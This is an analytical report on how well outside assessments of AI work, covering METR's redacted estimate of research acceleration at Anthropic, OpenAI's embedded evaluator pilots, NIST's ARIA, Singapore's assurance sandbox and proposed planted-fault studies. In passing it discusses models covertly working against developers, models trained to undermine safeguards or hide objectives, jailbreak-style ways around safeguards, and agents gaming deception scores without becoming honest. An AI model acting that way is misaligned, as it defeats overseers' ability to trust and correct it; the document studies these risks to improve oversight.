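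Researchers could avoid this problem by randomising the upgrade. When a new model comes out, half the participants would switch at once and the rest a few weeks later. Nobody would have to work without AI, a requirement that was the main obstacle in METR's second trial. The model's developer would have to keep the old model available, and the trial would measure only the effect of the new model relative to the old one. To find out whether either model is better than no AI, researchers would still need some people willing to work without it.

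## Outside assessors inside frontier AI companies

Some questions about frontier AI, such as how a model behaved during training or how much AI speeds up a company's own research, have to be answered from the company's records rather than from a finished model. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work on their premises, read some of those records and publish conclusions, often without the supporting evidence.

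Apollo Research argues that tests before release come too late, and that the risk depends on a company's procedures as well as its models, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use. METR's work at Anthropic is the fullest example so far of an outside assessor working inside a frontier AI company.

### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's review of the February 2026 report (METR, 2026) found that the section on AI that automates AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR thought the survey was of little use as evidence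 about risk because of its sample size, its questions and how Anthropic had framed them.

The speed of research matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the increase plausibly come from AI rather than more computing power. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

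In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

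METR therefore thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning. Only someone with access to the private version could have found the difference between it and the public one.

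### What METR could see

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

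METR neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, although Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations. The date each model became available to most employees was useful because it let METR place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as those it did.

On 15 October, two weeks before work on the November assessment ended, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a broader arrangement. Six METR staff would get employee-like access, with nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks, though METR has no legal power to demand records. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Most of the assessment predates this announcement,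 so the assessment is weak evidence of what employee-like access can achieve.

### How METR reached its estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and METR said it would not be surprised if the factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

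The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the design of the index. A ratio of 1.9 means 1.9 times the progress only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down. If each later point represented only 60% as much improvement, the ratio would be 1.1 (1.9 × 0.6). METR tried several assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

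When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

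The 80% figure is a judgement, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Its own trial of software developers had shown that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may also still have to wait weeks for a training run.

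### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR still thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

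Readers can check whether the conclusions follow from the published figures and how much the estimate changes under other assumptions, but not whether the redacted evidence supports the same conclusions. This gap is serious because the benchmark analysis alone is consistent with almost no acceleration, and METR relied on other evidence to settle on a figure of about two. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

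The House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, which is some reassurance that METR didn't misread the data, but Anthropic also supplied that data.

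### Anthropic's statement about its threshold

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it filed an amended document saying that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on its general pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of its existing ones (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

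A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements don't contradict each other, because the safety document covers only Mythos 5.2, while the filing concerns Anthropic's expectations for its research as a whole. The policy counts both expected and observed acceleration.

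Anthropic's statement therefore doesn't confirm METR's estimate, although both involve a factor of two. The two also use different baselines. METR compared the recent pace with an average over 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If that pace was 20% above METR's average, METR's ratio of 1.9 would be about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.2) by the policy's measure. Cotra, who had read only the public version, thought on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

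### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of each agreement.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Published terms |
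|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; one public report, on released models only |
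| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

The assessors write their own reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, but it can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the deal.

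Conversations with staff come under stricter rules. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These rules might deter employees from raising serious concerns.

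Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly describes how far the pilot's terms fall short of Altman's promise, and says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked on released models but failed on the internal one, the public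 would learn only that they worked on released models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of management but still part of OpenAI's structure.

On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, which may have left Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

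### Independence

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

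An unpaid assessor still depends on the company for access. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment, and OpenAI will have read the first report by then. This gives an assessor a reason to word damaging findings cautiously, even if nobody pressures it. New York's auditors had a similar problem, since several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The AI assessors are better placed in one respect, because they can publish without the company's consent.

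### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, proposes four assurance levels so that readers can tell a brief, limited check from a thorough one. The lowest level covers audits of a system over a limited period, and the highest requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

Neither company's arrangement reaches the highest level. METR's assessment and the pilots by Apollo and Transluce all have end dates, and each company can refuse requests for access. A company that wanted to mislead its assessors could withhold relevant records. METR acknowledged after its 2025 review that its methods would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the process.

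Transluce's pilot, which covers a handful of models for six weeks, looks closest to the lowest level. METR's work at Anthropic went further because it drew on interviews and on records from across the company. Its exact level depends on how METR checked that the records were complete, which is unclear from the published terms. The October agreement might qualify for a higher level if it becomes permanent and METR can find records for itself instead of asking for them.

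### Access and evidence

An announcement that six outside assessors have company laptops is evidence of what they could find out, but not of whether they looked in the right places or understood what they saw.

Access gives assessors less evidence where nobody has agreed on how to measure the risk. An accountant can check a company's books against accounting rules, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. A company can report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but its training may only have taught the model to do well on them. Even an assessor with full access would have trouble interpreting the scores.

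Outsiders also can't reproduce the most important findings. Researchers could test Epic's sepsis alarm at their own hospital, but anyone who doubts METR's figure of two can't check it at another company, because it applies only to Anthropic. Cotra adds that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement, since other researchers need to see the evidence to learn which methods work.

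Access still has value. METR used it to find that the public August report was more definite than the private one, and published figures showing how uncertain its own estimate was. A redacted assessment is better evidence than the company's word alone, provided the assessor can say what is missing. But it is hard to say how much better, because nobody has measured how often such assessors are right.

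### Protecting secrets while allowing checks

AI companies have reasons for secrecy besides avoiding embarrassment. Anthropic says that some of its information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. It also argues that publishing what makes its research faster could help competitors speed up. This last reason is consistent with the company's stated concern about safety, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to slow down. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't judge how much each one was needed.

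An AI company could run an outside team's code on its benchmark records and return only the acceleration ratio, much as Amsterdam ran the reporters' tests on its welfare records. The outside team would still have to trust that the records were complete.

Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its models to answer them. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs a program without revealing its contents to the machine's owner. It could hold both the model and the questions and release only the agreed results. This would suit tests of a model better than investigations, in which assessors often don't know what they are looking for until they find it.

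For written evidence, the company could let a second team read the unredacted report under a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. Redactions could also expire, since details that would help a competitor today may be of little use in two years. In the meantime, METR could publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. When the full text came out, readers could use the hash to confirm that it was the original.

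AI companies can sometimes publish more than they usually do. Mowshowitz reports, for example, that OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can analyse such data without special access, but they still have to trust that the company measured perplexity correctly.

### Testing the assessors

One way to test an assessor is to plant faults, as researchers did with the tools that check legal citations. OpenAI could train some models to undermine their own safeguards, mix them with ordinary ones and ask Apollo's team to identify them. Anthropic researchers reported a similar exercise in 2025 in which three of four teams found an objective the researchers had hidden in a model. The fourth team had no access to the model's internal workings or training data. This is some evidence that access helps, but four teams and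 one model are too few to estimate a detection rate.

Even 20 planted faults would give only a rough estimate of the share that assessors detect. If they found 16 of them (80%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 94%. The exercise would also need fault-free models, to count false alarms. Faults that people design may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, so the estimate would probably be too high.

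To test estimates like METR's, researchers could write a computer simulation of an AI company, set the true acceleration at 1.3 or 2, and give assessors the simulated benchmark scores, staffing figures and interview notes. If assessors reported about 2 in both cases, readers would know to discount such estimates. The researchers could publish all the records because they would be invented.

Two teams could also assess the same company separately, and the overlap in their findings could be used to estimate how many problems both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so if it also found half of all problems, there are about 30 in total (20 × 15 ÷ 10). Together the teams found 25 of them and missed about five. If only three were the same, the estimate would be 100, and they would have missed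 68. The method assumes that every problem is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. If both overlook the same obscure problems, or the company hides the same records from both, the true total will be higher than the estimate.

Later events can also test an assessor's judgements. In its review of the February report, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of a substantial speed-up in AI research, and by November both METR and Anthropic believed that one was under way. This counts only modestly in METR's favour because METR also made the later measurement. METR's view that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold is harder to check, because "plausibly" fits whether or not they had crossed it, and Anthropic's November decision depended on expectations about future models.

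Assessors could make such checks easier by giving probabilities for events that someone else will measure. METR might give a range for how far a public benchmark score will rise in the next year, with an 80% chance that the result falls inside it. After 20 such forecasts, about 16 results should have fallen inside their ranges. If only eight did, readers would know that METR's ranges were too narrow, even if Anthropic never released the redacted evidence.

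## Research programmes set up to produce the evidence

Several governments run or fund programmes to develop ways of testing AI. These programmes have published many methods and some results for particular systems, but little evidence that any method of assurance finds most of a system's faults or makes it safer to use.

### The ARIA pilot in the United States

Most benchmarks test a model by itself, so they miss what happens when people use it. NIST set up the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme to study both the model and its use. The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus et al., 2024) sets out three levels of testing and requires every application to go through all three.

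| Level | What testers do | What NIST wants to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Send a short list of fixed prompts | Whether the application and its safeguards work as claimed |
| Red teaming | Try to break the safeguards | How many violations people can produce, and under what conditions |
| Field testing | Use the application for an everyday task | How often users meet helpful or harmful output, how they perceive it and what they intend to do next |

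NIST chose three everyday tasks to stand in for risks that it couldn't test directly. In "TV Spoilers", the application should discuss a series without revealing what happens after a chosen episode. This represents the ability to withhold dangerous information, for example about biological materials. In "Meal Planner", the application should suggest recipes that suit a person's diet, which represents the risk that AI works less well for some groups. In "Pathfinder", it should give travel advice, which represents the risk of confident false statements.

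About 20 people contributed to the programme in 2024, none of them full-time, according to Technical.ly. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), reports that five organisations volunteered seven applications. The organisations let NIST's testers converse with the applications through a software connection. Afterwards, seven annotators labelled 508 of the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

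### How ARIA scored the applications

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring method, called a measurement tree. Each answer from an annotator or tester becomes a number from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. The answers to one question are combined into a score, those scores are combined into a score for each group of people, and so on up to a single figure. For the meal planner, annotators' labels of the field tests gave a score of 3.56 and users' own ratings gave 2.03. The field-testing score was their average, 2.80. The overall score is the highest of the scores for the three levels, so good results at two levels can't offset a bad one at the third.

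| | Application A (travel) | Application B (TV) | Application C (meals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns because each column covers a different application doing a different task. The scores also have no confidence intervals. Greenberg and colleagues collected users' opinions from only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

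The meal planner's score of 6.30 depends heavily on a few prompts. In its report on the pilot, NIST (2025) lists only eight prompts for that task, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including a request for them "the more raw, the better". If NIST had averaged the scores from the three levels instead of taking the highest, the overall score would have been 4.16.

Greenberg and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap between the scripted tests and users' opinions. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle isolated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble what people ask. When annotators scored whether the application basically worked, they gave it 9.00 for the scripted prompts and 1.88 for the field tests. Because annotators gave both scores, users' failure to notice faults can't explain the difference, so the prompts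 or the way NIST sent them are the more likely cause. With so few prompts, chance could also have contributed.

Annotators had trouble deciding whether an application had broken a rule. NIST reports their answers in two sets, "non-calibrated" and "calibrated". (Calibration usually means that annotators first agree on how to apply a question.) Annotators found a violation in 29% of the definite non-calibrated answers (185 of 630) and 18% of the definite calibrated ones (49 of 267). They couldn't tell in another 111 non-calibrated cases. The two sets may cover different conversations, but if calibration caused even half of the gap, it changed the violation rate more than many software updates would.

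### What ARIA produced

ARIA mainly produced a method. The example scores are evidence about three applications, but NIST identifies these only by letter, so a buyer can't use the scores. The rules also barred participants from advertising that they had taken part or making claims about their performance. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, and it kept them from treating a pilot as an endorsement.

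The pilot did not establish that results on its stand-in tasks predict results on the real ones. Developers train models specifically to refuse questions about biological weapons, but few train them to withhold television spoilers, so a model could do well on one task and badly on the other. NIST could check by testing a dozen applications on both tasks in a secure setting to see whether those that leak spoilers also leak dangerous information.

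There was also no comparison group. Every field tester used an AI application, so the results can't show whether people plan better trips with one than with a search engine. In the questionnaire, people reported how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, not whether they later did.

In October 2024, about 40 researchers took part in a red-teaming exercise linked to ARIA and found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST did not publish the completed report, reportedly for political reasons (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*).

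NIST had planned a larger evaluation to follow the pilot. NIST (2026) still listed ARIA among its research projects in March 2026, but by the end of September NIST's page about its laboratory's AI work promoted a different project and didn't mention ARIA. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces that project, a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own tests.

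### Singapore's pairing of deployers with testers

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot to test applications that organisations were already using or about to launch. By May the pilot had paired 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare, and that 12 of the 17 kept a human in the loop.

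AI Verify Foundation required testers to be independent of whoever built or deployed the application, and did not count checking paperwork as testing. Testers also had to test the whole application rather than just its model. This matters because a chatbot can fail even if its model is sound, for instance by retrieving an out-of-date document.

Pairing solved much of the access problem that New York's hiring auditors faced, because the organisation being tested had volunteered and controlled the application. But testers often couldn't see the steps between a question and the final answer, which made faults harder to trace. They also needed experts in each field to spend many hours deciding what counted as a right answer.

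Each deployer listed the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers examined some of these in the time available. Most deployers cared about accuracy, compliance with industry rules and harmful content. A hospital or bank knows its own work better than a government agency does, so the deployers' lists are a sensible place to start. However, a deployer has less reason to list risks that fall mainly on other people, such as poorer service for customers who write in a second language.

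Testers wrote questions for each application and rarely used standard benchmarks. They often added red teaming or simulated conversations to cover unusual cases. People or language models then judged the answers. An application could answer the same question differently each time, so a single try could miss a fault.

The foundation published a report with 17 case studies and practical advice, such as checking intermediate steps and calibrating language-model judges against human ones. According to AI Verify Foundation, participants found it harder to choose tests and interpret the results than to run the tests. That is useful for anyone planning such work, but the pilot can't show which testing method is better. Each application had only one or two testers, and the pairings of tester and application differed in the risks they covered and the measures they used. A low number of faults could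 therefore reflect either a good application or a poor tester.

### The successor programme and accreditation

The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) says participants must publish limited details of their methods, thresholds, difficulties and effort, but the test results stay confidential to the deployer and the tester. Participants can also exclude regulators. Confidentiality probably attracts companies that would otherwise refuse an outside test, but it leaves the public largely unable to tell how many applications had serious faults.

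By May 2026 the testers had examined 30 applications from 14 sectors, including those in the pilot (Roy Choudhury, 2026, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*). The foundation announced that it would begin accrediting testing firms against best practices in the third quarter of that year.

Accreditation could protect buyers from firms with no relevant skills. But best practices describe how a firm works, and nobody has measured how many faults firms find when they follow them. The foundation could add a practical examination in which each firm tests an application containing faults planted by the examiners.

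### Confiance.ai and Trustworthy Autonomous Systems

France's Confiance.ai and the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme (TAS) worked more on how to build trustworthy systems than on testing finished products. Responsible Ai UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written with the European Trustworthy AI Association, draws lessons from both. Confiance.ai has an online catalogue of its methods and tools. One TAS project, involving two universities and a hospital trust, built a prototype robot to help assess patients arriving at an emergency department. The project aimed to cut waiting times and doctors' workload.

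Researchers have made the most progress with older machine-learning systems, for which engineers can define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system should work safely. For example, an inspection camera might be approved for one production line under certain lighting. This is much harder for general-purpose models. Evaluations also still take a lot of manual work. Responsible Ai UK says it is a significant challenge to move the methods of TAS and Confiance.ai into large-scale industry.

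The paper says that involving users and experts from the start significantly improves a system's trustworthiness and usability. This is plausible, but teams that consult users may also have more money, time or skill. To measure the effect of consultation, a funder could randomly assign some of its projects to consult users and experts from the first month and others to consult them only before launch, then have the same outsiders test all the systems.

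The two organisations now aim to continue the work together. They point to the TAS hub as a model and ask how to create a sustained, international equivalent. They also note that the field has no robust process for recording and learning from AI failures.

### The UK AI Security Institute and the assurance roadmap

The UK AI Security Institute chooses its own questions when it tests frontier models, but it has no legal power to make companies share their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute publishes Inspect, free software for running tests that several other national institutes use, and awards grants to outside researchers. A vulnerability that it finds before release is evidence about that particular system and some evidence that the institute's testing works, but nobody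 can calculate a detection rate without knowing how many vulnerabilities it misses.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) set out the government's plans for the private firms that sell AI assurance. It counted at least 524 companies in Britain's assurance market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and projected that this contribution would reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country overcomes barriers to adopting AI. Independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market, and the roadmap aims to help them grow. An £11 million fund is meant to support new assurance technology.

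Britain's assurance market could reach £18.8 billion even if its firms found hardly any faults, as long as customers wanted their certificates, so growth alone would not show that assurance had improved. The fund would produce more useful evidence if it paid for trials of the firms' methods as well as for new tools.

The government that published the roadmap has since left office. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing 14 months after publication, still describe certifying assurance firms as something Britain could do. They argue that the AI Security Institute should set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would then certify firms that meet them. They also want the institute to make Inspect an industry standard and to study how to verify AI systems and trace what agents do.

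Their main reason is that the institute's access to new models has become less secure. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days, but the episode showed that another government could interrupt it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that this broader role would need a political decision and that the institute must not overstretch its technical staff. They also advise against making it a research funder. An institute responsible for helping British firms win business might also be less willing to report that those firms' tests don't work. It could reduce this risk by having someone else run the trials that compare firms.

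### Designing programmes to test assurance

The three testing programmes made different choices about who sets the questions and who sees the answers.

| | ARIA pilot | Singapore pilot and sandbox | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions | NIST | Deployers | The institute |
| What they tested | Seven volunteered applications | 30 applications, most already in use | More than 30 frontier models |
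| Access | Conversations with the application | Agreed between deployer and tester | Granted by developers |
| What the public can see | A method and example scores | Advice and case studies | Some test results, trends and free software |

Programmes need some shared measures before anyone can combine their results. Singapore, for example, could keep its deployers' own questions and add ten common ones. Measurement trees offer one way to combine results without reducing everything to a single number. Under the rule that Greenberg and colleagues propose, one application counts as less risky than another only if its score is no higher at any point in the tree. If applications B and C had done the same task, neither would rank above the other, because B did better in model testing (2.29 against 6.30) and C did better in field testing (2.80 against 4.29). A buyer would have to decide which kind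 of test matters more.

Researchers should also register their plans before they collect data. In the ARIA pilot, NIST decided after the tests which questions would count towards the validity score. That is reasonable when a team is developing a method, but it allows the team to choose, even unconsciously, the questions that give a tidy result. NIST says it can make these decisions at the design stage in future. Registration also lets outsiders see which studies a programme began but never published.

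A common test site would let different teams work on the same systems. NIST opened one, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Organisations submit data that nobody else has seen, which guards against contamination. Developers submit models, and NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The site began with only three tests and results from one model, according to NIST (2026), and it tests models rather than whole applications or the people using them. It could still host faulty applications on which teams compare assurance methods.

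To find out whether outside testing makes applications safer, a programme needs a comparison group. If more organisations apply to Singapore's sandbox than its testers can take, the foundation could draw lots to decide who goes first. It could then compare failures in the two groups' applications while the second group waits. Some organisations would have to wait anyway, so the lottery would not deprive either group of testing.

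Such a comparison would need many applications and a long follow-up. Suppose that 10% of untested applications and 5% of tested ones have a serious failure within a year. By a standard calculation, researchers would have to follow about 870 applications, half of them tested, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Singapore's testers examined 30 applications in 15 months. Several countries could pool their data, or researchers could count less serious failures, which are more common.

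Companies might refuse to take part if a programme published their failures by name. The foundation could instead publish totals, such as how many tests found a serious fault, what kind it was, and whether the deployer fixed it, delayed the launch or went ahead anyway. It could also report how many tests the participants abandoned. If a programme included only two banks, totals by sector might identify one of them, so the foundation would have to combine small groups.

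### A study of two assurance methods

A study with planted faults could produce useful results much sooner than one that waits for failures in use. It could usefully compare two methods that Singapore's testers commonly used. In one, testers write questions for the application and a language model scores the answers. The other is red teaming.

The researchers would start with a working application, such as an assistant that answers bank customers' questions, and make 90 versions of it. They would plant one serious fault in each of 60 versions and make only harmless changes to the other 30. The faults should come from real incidents. In one version, the assistant might quote last year's fees, and in another it might reveal another customer's balance if the request is worded in a certain way.

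Six firms would use the first method and six the second, because with only one firm per method, the study couldn't separate differences between the methods from differences between the firms. Each firm would test 15 randomly assigned versions, with every version tested once by each method. The firms would have 20 hours per version and wouldn't know which versions had faults. They could report at most ten problems per version, because a firm that reported everything it noticed would find more faults just by guessing.

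The original application may have faults that nobody planted, so the researchers would try to reproduce each reported problem in both the altered version and the original. If a problem appears only in the altered version, the firm has found the planted fault. If it appears in both, the researchers would record it as a separate finding rather than a false alarm.

Suppose the first method found 30 of the 60 planted faults and the second found 45:

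| | Red team found the fault | Red team missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Scored questions found the fault | 22 | 8 |
| Scored questions missed it | 23 | 7 |

Only the 31 faults that one method found and the other missed help to decide which method is better, because the methods agreed on the other 29. The red teams alone found 23 of the 31, and the scored questions alone found 8. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1% of the time. The table would also show that the two methods together find 53 of the 60 faults (88%), and researchers could use the seven that both missed to decide what kind of test to develop next.

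If the true detection rates were 50% and 75%, a study of this size would have roughly an 80% chance of showing a difference. It would need to be larger if firms using the same method varied a lot in skill. The 30 versions without planted faults would give only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. If three of the 30 produced false alarms, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 27%.

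The 180 tests would take 3,600 hours. At $150 an hour, they would cost $540,000, less than a third of the cost of the trial with novices in a biology laboratory. Preparing the faults and checking the reports would add to the cost.

The results would be evidence about a practice, but only for one kind of application and for faults that people know how to plant. They also wouldn't show whether anyone would fix the faults that were found. In a second stage, the researchers could give each firm's report to a different team of developers, have each team repair the application, and count the faults that remain.

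### AI agents as researchers

AI agents could make studies like this cheaper. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports that agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

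This evidence is about a practice and includes the comparison with human work that most of the government programmes lack. It covers failures that researchers could already measure, so an agent could try a change, see whether the score improved and try again. But an agent that tries hundreds of changes may find one that improves the score on a deception test without making the model more honest. Researchers should therefore keep a second test that the agents never see. They should also repeat the successful methods on larger models, which may respond differently.

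In a study of assurance methods, agents could build the 90 versions, check that each planted fault works and repeat the automated tests many times. People should still design some of the faults, because a language model may more easily spot those invented by a similar model, which would give the automated method an unfair advantage.

Agents seem much less able to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. A model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best result is weak evidence that models can judge proposals at all. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored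 below it.

The experts' labels are opinions about which proposals look promising. A programme could test those opinions by funding a random selection of the proposals that experts rated good enough, then checking years later which had produced methods that work. In the meantime, agents could carry out many of the cheaper proposals, including ones the experts rejected, and show how often the experts were wrong. But agents can't speed up a study that must run for a year to show whether an application fails.

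## Whether regulation should wait for evidence or require it

Singapore's sandbox, like most programmes that test AI, depends on companies that volunteer. A law can compel other companies to produce evidence, but legislators have to decide whether they know enough about the risks to pass one. They face what policy researchers call the evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

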